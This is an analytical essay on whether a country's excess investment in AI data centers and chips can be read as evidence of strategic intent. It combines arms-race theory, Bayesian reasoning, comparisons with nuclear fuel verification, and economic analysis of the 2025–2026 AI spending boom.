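Charles Glaser, a political scientist who studies arms races, has developed the closest academic counterpart to the argument from excess investment. He distinguishes states that want security from "greedy" states, which want to expand for reasons other than security. Greedy states may also want security (Glaser 1997, *The Security Dilemma Revisited*). A state that wants only security has little reason to buy more threatening forces than its defence requires, but a greedy state has one. Arming beyond that requirement is therefore evidence of greed. The argument about AI has the same form, with commercial demand in place of the needs of defence.

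Glaser and Fetter apply this reasoning to America's nuclear forces. The United States could deter China with a range of retaliatory options that leave China's own deterrent intact. If it chose instead to threaten that deterrent, China would have good reason to infer hostile motives, because a milder policy would have sufficed. The availability of that alternative reveals more about intent than the size of the budget does.

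Kydd's model of an arms race supports part of the argument by showing that a buildup can rationally make other states more afraid, because aggressive states are more likely to build. Peaceful states can sometimes reassure others by not building, and they are most likely to do so if they are weak or would find an arms race or a war especially costly.

Glaser recognizes that peaceful states also arm to excess, or seem to. In *Fear Factor* (Foreign Affairs, 2024), he describes a state that enlarges its army for extra safety and a rival that interprets this as greed. He thinks this happened when the Obama administration shifted more American forces to East Asia. China believed that the forces already there were sufficient for their stated purposes, so it saw the change as hostile. The two governments disagreed about how many forces were enough, and therefore about whether there was any excess.

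A state that wants only security can also have good reasons to buy offensive weapons. It may need them to protect allies, to retake territory lost early in a war, or to deter an attack by threatening a counterattack. It may also buy them because attacking is sometimes much easier than defending. States also make mistakes. *When Are Arms Races Dangerous?* (Glaser 2004) treats some buildups as so poorly matched to a state's circumstances that they reduce its own security.

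In Glaser's argument, the behavior makes greed more probable but does not prove it. How much more probable depends on how often secure or frightened states behave the same way. If they do so as often as greedy states, observers learn nothing about motives. Jervis noted that governments tend to assume the worst when they cannot infer motives from weapons. Glaser calls this logically flawed, because an observation that does not distinguish between motives should not change beliefs.

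### Rosato's reply

Sebastian Rosato, a political scientist at the University of Notre Dame, doubts that great powers can read one another's intentions with any confidence. In the Belfer Center's *Why the United States and China Are on a Collision Course* (2015), he defines intentions as plans about the threat or use of force. Only a handful of people know these plans, even in a democracy, and they can lie about them.

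Rosato thinks weapons are a poor guide to intent too. Delegates at the World Disarmament Conference of 1932 could not agree on which weapons were offensive, and great powers have so many missions that they need a mix of weapons anyway. Knowing a state's goals would not be enough to identify its plans either, because a state that wants only security might plan to get it by eliminating its rivals. This complicates Glaser's argument, because an observer who correctly infers a state's motive from its spending may still not know its plan.

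Rosato adds that intentions change, because new leaders take office and existing leaders change their minds when technology or the balance of power shifts. This objection applies especially to data centers, because a government may inherit buildings its predecessor paid for and use them differently.

Glaser, Kydd, Mark Haas and John Owen replied to Rosato in *Correspondence* (2015). The argument continues in *Correspondence* (Doshi, Ghiselli and colleagues, 2026), where critics of an article that found continuity in China's aims object that it overlooked open clashes with China's neighbours and a growing tolerance for risk.

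Rosato argues persuasively that governments can seldom be confident of each other's intentions, but they seldom need to be confident before they act. If an observation raises the probability of a hostile programme from 10 percent to 50 percent, a government still doesn't know whether the programme exists, but it could reasonably spend much more on finding out.

### The arithmetic of evidence

Most people reason by starting from a prior judgment and revising it as new information arrives. Arms Control Wonk's *Intelligence Analysis and Bayesian Analysis* (2004) describes intelligence work in these terms and complains that the American agencies' work on foreign anti-satellite weapons was "all method, no evidence". Bayes' theorem, a basic result in probability, gives the size of the revision:

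odds after the observation = odds before it × likelihood ratio

Suppose an analyst initially sees a 10 percent chance that a state has a particular strategic intent, which is odds of 1 to 9. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observation if the state has that intent, divided by its probability if the state does not. The numbers in the table are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones.

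| Observation | Probability with the intent | Probability without it | Likelihood ratio | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Something innocent states almost never do | 0.5 | 0.01 | 50 | about 85% |
| Overbuilding in ordinary times | 0.9 | 0.1 | 9 | 50% |
| Overbuilding during a boom | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | about 14% |

Suppose that, of 1,000 states, 100 have the intent and 900 do not. In ordinary times, 90 of the 100 overbuild, and so do 90 of the 900, so half of the states that overbuild have the intent. During an investment boom, 540 of the 900 overbuild, while 90 of the 100 still do. Only a seventh of the states that overbuild then have the intent.

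The analyst sees the same half-empty buildings in both cases, and a state with strategic intent is equally likely to have built them. The only difference is that states without that intent now build them more often, which removes most of the observation's value as evidence of intent.

The observation in the first row is much stronger evidence of intent than overbuilding, because it so rarely has an innocent cause. This is true even though only half of the states with the intent produce it, while nine tenths of them overbuild. An analyst who asks only whether the evidence fits a strategic programme will miss this difference, since overbuilding fits one very well.

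Evidence that seems strong can also be weak if the analyst has underestimated the innocent explanation. If the true figure in the first row were 0.1 instead of 0.01, belief would rise only to about 36 percent. The CIA made roughly this mistake with Iraq's aluminium tubes when it underrated the chance that they were for rockets.

The figures also depend on which grade of intent the analyst is testing for. If the test is for an active programme, states that merely want insurance count as lacking the intent. These states also overbuild, which raises the probability of overbuilding without the intent, so overbuilding is weaker evidence of an active programme.

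Two analysts can follow the rule and still disagree. During the boom, one who starts at 50 percent should move to 60, and one who starts at 2 percent should move to about 3. Officials often weigh evidence less well than this. Yarhi-Milo used more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports, along with interviews, to study how American officials judged the Soviet Union and how British officials judged Nazi Germany. Her cases best fit the idea that observers attend selectively to evidence. Leaders give great weight to vivid impressions from personal meetings, while intelligence agencies concentrate on counting weapons, which they are good at. Data centers are also easy to count, so an agency might give them more weight than their likelihood ratio justifies.

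### Several indicators with one cause

Analysts rarely rely on a single observation. They might find a glut of data centers, a low utilization rate and cheap loans from state banks. Suppose each has a likelihood ratio of 3. If the three are independent, the analyst can multiply the ratios to get 27, which raises a 10 percent belief to 75 percent.

But one subsidy scheme could easily produce all three. Cheap loans lead to too many data centers, which leads to idle chips. In the extreme case, anyone who knows about the loans can predict the other two observations whether or not the state has the intent. Those two then add no evidence, so the combined ratio stays at 3 and belief rises only to 25 percent.

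The analyst has to ask how probable each new indicator is given those already observed, to avoid counting the same evidence three times. Idle chips would be further evidence of strategic intent if they were more common in strategic programmes than in other subsidised ones. Likewise, five articles that all repeat one estimate of China's idle capacity are a single piece of evidence.

*Against Optimism*, a chapter of Rosato's 2021 book, rejects the view that clues that reveal little individually can be reliable in combination, according to its abstract. This is too strong as a general rule. Five independent clues, each twice as likely if a state has a given intent as if it does not, would together raise the probability of that intent from 10 percent to about 78 percent. Rosato's pessimism is easier to defend when the clues share a cause, as the usual indicators of excess AI investment often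 do.

### Strategic spending in commercial form

An index is useful only while the state cannot easily manipulate it. A government that knows its rivals are looking for data centers without customers can arrange customers for its own. It could place strategic orders through private companies, pay a friendly firm to sign a long lease, or let ordinary businesses use the chips until it wants them back. Rosato expects this sort of behavior because a state planning aggression may try to appear peaceful until it is ready.

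Disguise lowers the probability that a state with the intent will visibly overbuild. Suppose half of the strategic overbuilders hide their surplus during the boom, reducing that probability from 0.9 to 0.45. The probability for states without the intent is still 0.6, so the likelihood ratio falls to 0.75. Visible overbuilding would then be slight evidence *against* the intent, and would lower the probability of intent from 10 percent to about 8. The numbers are invented, but they show that effective concealment can reverse the meaning of an indicator as well as weaken it.

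Rosato notes that a peaceful state may also try to look aggressive to deter others. A government that feared it was falling behind in AI might therefore announce enormous computing parks that it had no real plan to fill, hoping that observers would mistake them for a strategic programme.

Voluntary openness could make disguise harder, but only if it would hinder a secret programme. Kydd points out that an aggressive state will copy a concession that has no military value. A government that published the customer lists of a few data centers while keeping others closed would give up almost nothing, so this should do little to reassure rivals. Letting inspectors examine the workloads of every large cluster would be more convincing, but it might also expose commercial and military secrets that a peaceful state has good reason to protect. To reassure rivals, a concession has to be risky enough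 to put off an aggressive state but not a peaceful one.

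## What counts as commercial demand for compute

An analyst can judge whether a country's computing power is excessive only by counting its chips and comparing the total with commercial demand. Compute has no equivalent of uranium enriched past the civilian level, because the same chips can be used for a chatbot or for military planning. The argument about AI therefore depends on measuring commercial demand, while the technical argument about Iran's uranium enrichment did not.

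### Distinguishability and integration

Hickey builds on the political scientists Vaynman and Volpe, who describe dual-use technologies by two properties. Distinguishability depends on what the technology looks like, whether its military and civilian versions are developed and deployed differently, and how quickly one can become the other. Integration is how widely and deeply armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Integration matters because inspectors who examine a highly integrated technology also learn a lot about other things.

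By these measures, military and civilian uses of nuclear technology are harder to tell apart than people often assume. The same centrifuges can make reactor fuel or bomb material, so inspectors have to enter the plants and measure what the centrifuges produce. States have mostly let them in, partly because nuclear technology has few uses, so an inspector at an enrichment plant learns little about the country's army or its other industries.

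Compute is especially difficult to monitor because its military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart and both sectors use it widely. An inspector who could see everything a large cluster was running might see bank records, drug designs and army logistics. The United States and the Soviet Union had a similar problem with spacecraft. Between 1978 and 1989 they failed three times to agree on limits on anti-satellite weapons. The Soviets wanted the limits to cover the American Space Shuttle, since a craft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. The Americans said the shuttle was civilian but struggled to prove it.

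Of the three inputs to AI, Hickey rates algorithms lowest, at "very low", because developers keep the details secret and a finished model fits into a fairly small file that someone could move unnoticed. He rates data "low". The huge, general datasets used in early training reveal little about a developer's purpose. The smaller sets used later to specialise a model reveal more, for example if they consist of satellite images of missiles, but specialising a model is cheap, so a civilian model can quickly become a military one.

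Compute rates highest of the three, at "low/medium", but an observer still has to find the chips, establish that they are running large general-purpose models, tell training from inference, and determine whether the purpose is civilian or military. Hickey thought that soldiers' needs could help somewhat with the last step. Field equipment needs durable and reliable chips more than fast ones, so he expected armed forces to use older designs there. But intelligence analysis and weapons research can run on ordinary chips in ordinary data centers.

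Military and civilian uses of a technology can become easier to tell apart over time. In the early 1960s, American analysts had trouble telling Soviet space rockets from missiles because both used the same boosters and launch sites. A decade later, the missiles were in hardened silos, while the space rockets were larger and flew from well-known sites. Military computing has no comparable physical feature that sets it apart from commercial computing.

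Commercial demand is ambiguous because a defence ministry that rents chips at the market price is also a paying customer. Suppose businesses rent 40 percent of a data centre and the army rents the rest. The centre is full and profitable, so it shows no investment beyond commercial demand, even though most of its work is strategic. An analyst could subtract the army's share, but would first have to identify it.

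### Three baselines for one data center

Even when every tenant of a data center is an ordinary business, an analyst could measure demand as what customers pay for today, or as what they will probably pay for over the life of the building. A government might also count benefits that no customer pays for. These baselines can give very different estimates of demand for the same building.

A hypothetical data center costs $10 billion and lasts five years. It earns $4 billion a year after running costs when full, and proportionally less when partly full. In its first year it is 40 percent full and earns $1.6 billion. The other 60 percent has no customer, so $6 billion of the cost looks excessive if demand is measured by present use.

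An investor would instead add up the earnings from all five years, discounting later ones because money received sooner can earn a return elsewhere:

value today = sum of (each year's earnings ÷ 1.1^year), at a discount rate of 10 percent

The first year's $1.6 billion is then worth about $1.45 billion today, and the same sum a year later about $1.32 billion. If the center stays 40 percent full, its earnings are worth about $6.1 billion in total, for a loss of $3.9 billion. The loss is smaller than the $6 billion excess because the center only needs to stay 66 percent full to break even.

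Now suppose use grows by 50 percent a year until the center is full. The center is 40 percent full in the first year, 60 percent in the second, 90 percent in the third and full after that. Its earnings are worth about $11.4 billion, for a profit of $1.4 billion. Growth of about 29 percent a year would be enough to break even.

Finally, suppose use stays flat but the government believes the center also brings the country $1.2 billion a year in benefits such as university research. Over five years, those benefits are worth another $4.5 billion, which raises the total to $10.6 billion.

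| Baseline | Assumption | Investment it justifies | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present paid use | 40% of the center has customers | $4.0 billion | $6.0 billion |
| Forecast paid use | Use stays at 40% | $6.1 billion | $3.9 billion |
| Forecast paid use | Use grows 50% a year until full | $11.4 billion | none |
| Wider economic benefit | Use stays at 40%, plus $1.2 billion a year | $10.6 billion | none |

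An outsider who visits in the first year sees the same building in all four cases. Cheap credit would not change the result for flat demand, because five years of $1.6 billion come to only $8 billion even without discounting. Falling prices could reverse the result for growing demand. If the center's earnings per unit of use fell by 10 percent a year, it would be worth about $9.1 billion and lose money.

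Whether building the center was rational therefore depends on the owner's forecast, which outsiders usually cannot see. The owner may not be sure of it either. An owner who gives growth a 75 percent chance and flat demand a 25 percent chance would expect the center to be worth almost exactly what it cost. If those odds are right, about a quarter of such owners will have a center that is 40 percent full for five years. Outsiders would then see the unused capacity and a large loss, even though the decision was reasonable when the owner made it.

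Recent forecasts have been wrong in the other direction. The Technology Express' *Nvidia H100 Prices Surge as AI Demand Outpaces Supply* notes that the market had expected the cost of renting Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, to keep falling. Instead, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, the hourly price on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, and capacity for immediate hire sold out. An analyst who used the October price to value a data center would have assumed a rental price more than a quarter below the March price.

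Present use is easier to observe than a forecast, but the public figures are still rough. *AWS Vs. Microsoft Azure Vs. Google Cloud Q3 Earnings Face-Off* (Haranas, 2026) cites an estimate that businesses spent $168 billion on cloud infrastructure services in the third quarter of 2026. That figure includes ordinary storage and web hosting but leaves out the compute that AI developers own and use themselves. Present use is also a poor standard for any growing industry, because companies have to build before their customers arrive.

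### Benefits that no customer pays for

Some of the wider benefits a government might count are economic, such as research or faster adoption of AI by local companies. Others concern security. Leicht's *Datacenter Delusions* gives several reasons for a country to run AI at home. Some data is too sensitive to send abroad, and some systems, such as power grids, cannot tolerate an interruption. A country might also want to train its own military models so that outsiders cannot predict their decisions.

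Leicht also points out that a country can store oil or gas but not the output of AI models, so losing access to foreign services would hurt immediately. This makes domestic compute easier to defend as insurance than Iran's enrichment, since Iran could have stockpiled imported fuel instead. But Leicht thinks the gain in independence is small, because the country would still need to import new chips and models.

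An analyst who counts protection against a cut-off as demand will miss the strategic motive, because such insurance is one of the grades of strategic intent. However, leaving out every wider benefit would make a government that subsidises compute for its universities appear to have a hidden purpose. It makes sense to count civilian benefits and exclude security benefits, but one data center can provide both, and a government can claim almost any value for either. In the example, a claimed benefit of just over $1 billion a year is enough to eliminate the excess under flat demand.

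The analyst also cannot assume that the government has worked out how much compute it needs. Leicht argued in 2025 that most middle powers with ambitious compute projects had no convincing estimate of their demand and no clear strategy for using the capacity. He called the amount a country would need to run all its own AI services a "moving target", because it depends on how efficient the models become and how much compute they use to answer each question.

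### Forecasting a reactor's fuel

A reactor's fuel needs are much easier to forecast. *Uranium Markets*, a guide from the World Nuclear Association, the industry's trade body, explains that nuclear plants are expensive to build but cheap to fuel, so their owners run them near full capacity whatever the state of the economy. Demand for uranium therefore depends mainly on the number of reactors. Each new gigawatt of capacity needs 300 to 450 tonnes of uranium for its first load and about 150 tonnes a year afterwards. Technical improvements change this only slightly. Getting a quarter more energy from each tonne of fuel, at the levels now common, reduces the uranium needed by just 4 to 5 percent, because the fuel needs more enrichment.

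Outsiders can do this calculation. Iran's plan for 7,000 megawatts of nuclear power would have required roughly 1,000 tonnes of uranium a year. In 2005, American officials could compare that requirement with Iran's known deposits without seeing any confidential Iranian forecast.

Utilities also commit themselves early. Most uranium is sold under contracts of 3 to 15 years, and American reactors typically get less than a tenth of theirs from the spot market, according to *US nuclear plants face widening uranium supply gap, EIA warns*. The US Energy Information Administration can estimate the combined gap in their supplies over the next decade, which it puts at 184 million pounds. International agencies project reactor requirements to 2050 in a reference work described by the Laka Foundation.

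Forecasts of nuclear fuel demand have weaknesses too. The World Nuclear Association expects the world's fuel requirements to more than double between 2025 and 2040, but this depends on which reactors companies build and retire. Definitions of demand also differ. Nuclear Engineering International's *Nuclear fuel demand will it carry on rising* distinguishes the fuel reactors will load from the fuel operators buy in a given year, which can differ when operators draw on their stocks. But new reactors take years to build and are hard to hide, so an observer has plenty of warning of the demand they will add. By contrast, a data center can gain or lose most of its customers in months with no visible change to the building.

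### Peers, prices and contracts

An analyst may not need to measure demand exactly, because a very large excess of investment over demand should show up in comparisons with similar countries, in rental prices or in customer contracts.

An analyst can compare countries without forecasting AI as a whole. If the analyst is too pessimistic about AI, the error applies to every country and largely cancels out. Leicht estimated in 2025 that the United Arab Emirates might come to hold 5 to 10 percent of the world's compute if its chip deal with the United States went well. He put the European Union's planned "gigafactories" and France's projects together at about 2 percent. The Emirates' share would be very large for a country of about 11 million people.

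The obvious explanation is that the Emirates want to export compute as they export oil, so their own population is the wrong measure of their market. That plan is commercial but may also be strategic. Leicht notes that a large exporter could restrict supply to put pressure on its customers, or switch sides in a crisis between the United States and China and take its imported chips with it. Comparing countries can therefore identify an unusual one without explaining its behaviour. It would also miss overbuilding if all the countries did it at once.

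Prices are a more direct test of whether a market has far more compute than customers want, because a surplus should push rents down, eventually below the cost of providing the compute. The rise in H100 rents is therefore good evidence against a general surplus in early 2026. It doesn't rule out a local one, because chips in a remote county may be the wrong type or too poorly connected for the customers bidding up prices elsewhere. Strategic purchases also raise rents, so a tight market does not prove the demand is civilian.

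Analysts also have to choose which price to use. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) compared an index of actual transactions in mid-October with advertised rates. The median advertised rate was $3.53, 29 percent above the transaction index, which is enough to make a loss look like a profit.

Signed contracts are probably the best evidence, because they turn a private forecast into a commitment that outsiders can sometimes see. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) adds up the face value of contracts for AI compute, including optional amounts up to a cap. It lists $441.7 billion of Anthropic's commitments as non-cancelable. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276.2 billion whether or not it uses the capacity,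 although it pays only as they deliver it. The owner of the data center in the example could be much more confident of filling it with a tenant bound by such a contract.

A long lease moves the risk of misjudging demand from the landlord to the tenant, which must find enough customers to pay the rent. A utility that signs a ten-year uranium contract usually has a reactor that will need the fuel, while an AI developer is relying on sales it has not yet made. Since OpenAI and Anthropic account for 89 percent of the total, if either overestimates its sales, a large amount of apparent demand would turn out to be excess.

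Together, these three kinds of evidence could support a rough test. Suppose a state has several times as much compute as similar economies, local rents do not cover the cost of providing it, and hardly any tenants have signed leases, yet the state keeps building. Only a very optimistic forecast would justify the next data center, and an analyst could reasonably call the investment excessive without knowing the exact level of demand.

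The test is easiest to apply to companies that must publish their finances. Anthropic's contract terms are known because it has filed to sell shares to the public. OpenAI has not filed, and the cancellation terms of most of its contracts are undisclosed. A government renting compute for a secret programme would have even less reason to disclose its contracts.

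## Why economic irrationality is hard to prove during an investment boom

Large American technology companies publish detailed accounts, so they are a good test of the premise that no commercial motive explains excess investment in AI. They are spending far more on AI than it currently earns, but economists have several explanations that don't involve a hidden purpose or a state. The companies may expect AI to become hugely valuable, they may fear losing a race with each other, or they may be making a mistake.

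### How much American companies spend and earn

*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together spent more than $210 billion on capital expenditure in the third quarter of 2026, 84 percent more than a year earlier. In January the four planned to spend roughly $640 billion over the year, and by October they planned to spend between $720 billion and $740 billion. The table lists these plans alongside third-quarter results from *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负* (王, 2026). Free cash flow is the money a company has left from its operations after paying for capital expenditure.

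| Company | Planned capital expenditure, 2026 | Free cash flow, third quarter | Cloud revenue, third quarter (yearly growth) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | about $220 billion | −$33.5 billion | $46.0 billion (39%) |
| Alphabet | $195–205 billion | −$9.1 billion | $30.7 billion (103%) |
| Microsoft | $170 billion | $18.6 billion | $33.2 billion (48%) |
| Meta | $135–145 billion | −$2.1 billion | not a major cloud seller |

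A company can have negative free cash flow without running out of money. Meta still has more than $82 billion in cash and securities (Phillips, 2026, *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club*). Alphabet's free cash flow figure also includes a European fine and a stock of AI chips that it plans to sell. But the companies can no longer pay for everything out of earnings, and Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees (2026, *Financing the AI boom*) expect them to rely increasingly on debt.

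They have also promised to spend much more later. Together with Oracle, the four have commitments of more than $3 trillion, according to a Bloomberg count. IT之家's *AI基建掀起军备竞赛* (2026) divides that total into $1.3 trillion of leases and $1.9 trillion of other purchases. Some of Meta's leases run for 30 years. The total includes some things unrelated to data centers, such as Meta's consumer devices and content that Amazon and Alphabet license.

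As a share of GDP, AI investment in 2026 is forecast to exceed the peak of the late-1990s telecoms boom. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) puts the capital expenditure of the same five companies at 1.2 percent of American GDP in 2025 and a forecast 2.4 percent in 2026. Telecoms investment peaked at about 1.5 percent. *The AI buildout enters the show-me-the-money phase* (Peck, 2026) reports an estimate by the economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh that AI infrastructure will cost $10.3 trillion through 2032. That would be 3.6 percent of GDP a year, a larger share than America spent on building its railways, highways or electric grid. These comparisons are rough. Columbia Business School gives Van Nieuwerburgh's figure as about 2.8 percent, and Wachter and Wachter divide the companies' worldwide spending by American GDP alone.

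AI revenue is harder to measure than AI spending. The cloud figures in the table include ordinary storage and web hosting, and Zitron's sceptical essay *The AI Demand Bubble* points out that Amazon, Google and Microsoft do not report their AI revenue separately. Stanford economists Jared Bernstein and Ryan Cummings estimate that six large builders have spent nearly $1 trillion more since 2024 than they have earned from AI. According to Peck, they also found that the companies would have to at least triple their AI revenue in 2027 for the investment to pay off. A Goldman Sachs analysis also found AI revenue below break-even, although the bank is more hopeful about eventual returns.

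Some AI revenue is growing quickly enough to make such a recovery imaginable. Anthropic had $4.6 billion in revenue in 2025 and an operating loss of nearly twice that. By the second quarter of 2026, its sales were running at more than $65 billion a year.

The trillion-dollar gap does not prove that the investment is irrational. Whether the investment makes sense depends mostly on how fast demand grows, as with the hypothetical data center that was 40 percent full.

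### A race that leads every company to overspend

A company might also build too much because its rivals are building. *The AI Investment Cycle* (Goswami, 2026) argues that investing heavily is the best choice for any large company, whatever its rivals do.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that five companies each spend $100 billion on compute. They share a market worth $900 billion in proportion to their spending, so each earns $180 billion in revenue and $80 billion in profit. One of them considers spending another $50 billion. This would increase the revenue of the whole market by only $20 billion, since most of the extra compute would serve customers who could have bought from someone else. But the company's share would rise from 20 percent to about 27 percent, and its revenue to $251 billion. It would gain $71 billion in revenue by spending $50 billion, and $51 billion of that revenue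 would come from its rivals.

If the others do the same, every share returns to 20 percent. The market is now worth $1 trillion, and each company invests $150 billion and receives $200 billion in revenue, so its profit falls from $80 billion to $50 billion. Yet no company would want to cut back alone, because its profit would fall to $40 billion if it spent $100 billion while the others spent $150 billion. Together, the five have spent an extra $250 billion to produce an extra $100 billion of revenue.

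*The AI investment race* (Rungcharoenkitkul, 2026) develops this idea into a full model. The paper appeared in a series from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks. The model assumes that a few companies will end up with most of the market and that investing early gives a head start. Companies can borrow to invest and can buy stakes in one another. Their hardware is specialised, so a company forced to sell it in a bust will get a low price.

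*The AI investment race* models companies that each weigh their own expected gain against their own cost and ignore the losses they cause their rivals. Each company therefore invests more than it would if it counted those losses. Using company accounts and disclosed deals to set the model's numbers, the paper estimates that the industry invests about 1.5 times as much as would be best for society. The estimate rises to about three times if demand is less elastic, meaning that customers buy relatively little extra when prices fall. Extra compute then adds less value, but it still helps its owner take business from rivals.

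In the model, larger booms also end in deeper busts. Companies that rush to invest with borrowed money make a bust more likely, and the failure of one can spread to others through their financial links. The BIS's *Annual Economic Report 2026* (2026) uses the model to compare a case where AI earns its full expected revenue with one where its productivity is half as high. The industry's total surplus falls as companies commit more money, and it can become negative in the low-productivity case.

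The exact figures depend on a few winners taking most of the market, which may not happen. Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of the AI industry, argues that AI companies may resemble airlines, with high costs, intense competition and thin margins (Fortune, 2026). But companies only have to believe in a winner-take-most market for the race to start. The model includes no government, yet the industry in it invests between 1.5 and three times the efficient amount.

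Circular financing makes commercial demand harder to measure. For example, a cloud company might invest $10 billion in an AI developer that agrees to buy $10 billion of computing from it. The cloud company can then report a large contract that it funded itself. The BIS says that such deals account for a sizeable share of the sector's future revenue and that their terms are usually poorly disclosed. Signed contracts are therefore weaker evidence of demand when the seller helped finance the buyer.

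### What the spending implies about expectations

Wachter and Wachter use investment figures to infer what companies must believe about AI. They assume that companies seek profit and add capital, such as chips and data centers, until the last dollar of it only just pays for itself. In their model, the amount of capital companies want is proportional to the productivity of the AI sector.

Their calculation begins with 2022, before the boom, when Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle invested $155 billion. The model assumes that a quarter of AI capital wears out or becomes obsolete each year, and that the companies were then only replacing what they lost. They must therefore have had about $620 billion of it. From 2024 to 2027, actual and projected investment comes to $2,452 billion. If productivity has multiplied by *m*, then:

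$2,452 billion = $620 billion × (0.25 + (*m* − 1) + 0.75*m*)

The 0.25 replaces the capital lost in the first year, and *m* − 1 expands the stock to its new size. The 0.75*m* replaces a quarter of that larger stock in each of the next three years. Solving for *m* gives about 2.7, so the companies are investing as if the productivity of AI had nearly tripled. If the true increase is smaller, the investment as a whole will lose money.

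The result depends a good deal on Wachter and Wachter's estimate that the five companies will spend $1,090 billion in 2027, a year for which none of them had issued formal guidance. If spending in 2027 only matched the $755 billion forecast for 2026, the equation would give about 2.4, which is still a large increase.

Wachter and Wachter say that their method identifies the boom that managers believe in, which may not be real. Managers can be too optimistic as a group, as they were about fibre-optic cables in the late 1990s. A race for market share could also inflate the estimate. To check this, the economists treat each company as if it expected to be the only survivor. The implied increase in productivity then ranges from 2.0 for Amazon to 6.1 for Oracle across the five companies, so the race alone does not explain the optimism.

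How much a company or a state spends depends on both what it wants and what it expects. Wachter and Wachter assume that companies want profit, and infer what they expect. An analyst who infers strategic intent from excess investment instead assumes that the spender expects about as much demand as the analyst does, and infers what the spender wants. Spending figures alone cannot show which assumption is right, so inferring intent from them requires separate evidence of what the spender expected.

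Amazon told investors in October 2026 that its cloud business could grow by more than 40 percent in both 2027 and 2028. Meta said that its Muse model is very expensive to run for now, but that it expects to make the model more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year, which would allow the model to become profitable. Executives have an interest in sounding optimistic, but investors can check forecasts this specific. The forecasts also describe how the investment could earn revenue, and an analyst would have to disprove that account before concluding that the investment had some other purpose.

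### Mistakes and useful bubbles

*The U.S. Is Betting the Economy on 'Scaling' AI* (Storm, 2025) argues that the investment is a mistake. Storm, an economist at Delft University of Technology, expects AI revenue to fall far short of justifying the more than $5 trillion that companies plan to invest in data centers over five years. He thinks customers will not pay enough for the "rather modest services" that language models offer, and that Chinese competition will push prices down while the cost of running the models rises. He expects companies to borrow heavily to buy chips that may be obsolete in two or three years. He also expects shortages of workers, electrical equipment and grid connections, which might increase the time needed to build a data center from about two years to seven or more. He argues that adding more chips and data is bringing diminishing returns and will not lead to AGI.

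Recent evidence weighs against two of these claims. Anthropic's revenue growth shows that customers will pay a lot for language models. According to SemiAnalysis, the most visible new source of demand in early 2026 was groups of AI agents carrying out multi-step tasks. This is hard to reconcile with Storm's view that the models are only modestly useful. There is more support for Storm's point about construction delays. Microsoft spent less than planned in the third quarter because other companies were late in delivering computing capacity to it. But delays also make a surplus of compute less likely, which partly undermines the rest of his case.

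His warning about debt remains plausible, and the BIS shares it. If he is right about the outcome, the explanation is that managers and investors were too optimistic and feared missing out, and a government might have had no part in it.

Others think a bubble could leave something useful behind. The BIS compares the AI boom with the canal mania of the 1830s, the British railway mania of the 1840s and the dotcom boom of the 1990s. In each case, a real technological advance attracted more capital than commercial returns could justify, and the reversal caused a recession. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026) notes that the fibre networks of the early 2000s eventually proved useful, although their financing and timing were often wrong. Cummings similarly expects AI to produce trillions of dollars in profits one day, but not as soon as today's investment requires.

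AI chips may be less useful after a crash than fibre was, because they do not last as long. After the telecoms crash of 2001, new companies could buy long-lived networks cheaply. Kshirsagar and Chen (2026), in *The AI Infrastructure Revenue Gap*, doubt that surplus AI chips would help new competitors in the same way. Princeton CITP's *Lifespan of AI Chips* puts the chips' useful life at one to three years, while companies spread their cost over five or six. But about 35 percent of Alphabet's investment in technical infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 went to data centers, which it expects to last between seven and 40 years.

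A bust might therefore leave a country with plenty of buildings and electrical capacity, and a stock of ageing chips. A government could later use these for a strategic programme even if it had no part in building them. That use would be some evidence of the government's intentions at that point, but little evidence of why the companies built them.

### Excessive for whom?

People who call the AI boom irrational may mean that companies will lose money, or that society would be better off if they invested less. These are separate claims. In the example of the five companies, spending an extra $50 billion made sense for the first company but was a waste for the economy, because it added only $20 billion of revenue overall. The spending was also not evidence of what the government of the country where the company operated intended.

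Companies' investment plans can also be reasonable individually but impossible to fulfil together. If five companies each build enough compute to serve 30 percent of the same market, their combined capacity could serve 150 percent of it. Each might have had good grounds for hoping to win 30 percent. An analyst who adds up their capacity will find a large excess over commercial demand, but will not find any company that knowingly invested beyond it.

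It is therefore very hard to show that private companies' excess investment has no commercial explanation. By the BIS model's estimates, competition alone could raise investment to three times the efficient level, and optimism or error could raise it further. A government might still have strategic reasons for encouraging the race, for example by approving power plants faster, but the evidence for that would have to come from its policies, because the companies' spending would look much the same either way.

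Race dynamics are also a reason to think that innocent overbuilding becomes common during a boom, which was the assumption in the earlier likelihood-ratio example.

### The verdict on overbuilding in 2025 and 2026

Even a claim of excess can become outdated in a few months. In 2025, many observers expected a glut of AI chips. Nvidia was introducing its Blackwell chips, which could do the same work as the older H100s for much less money, so the market expected H100 rents to keep falling. According to SemiAnalysis, financial analysts criticised companies that assumed their chips would keep earning money for six years.

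H100 rents rose over the winter amid a general shortage. SemiAnalysis found that customers had already booked all the new capacity due to open before August or September 2026. Some customers were bidding $14 an hour for newer chips at Amazon. Others renewed H100 contracts at the rate they had agreed two or three years earlier, some for another four years. These renewals make it hard to argue that chips are worthless after three years.

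Chips that looked like overbuilding in autumn 2025 were therefore scarce by spring 2026, and H100 rents still appeared firm that October.

The shortage does not prove that the entire boom is sound. Prices rose partly because of supply problems, as the cost of memory chips soared and some operators delayed or abandoned new data centers. SemiAnalysis also sells research on this market and helps arrange rentals, so it is not neutral. High rents for existing chips don't guarantee customers for all the capacity that companies will add in 2027, and the market could return to a surplus.

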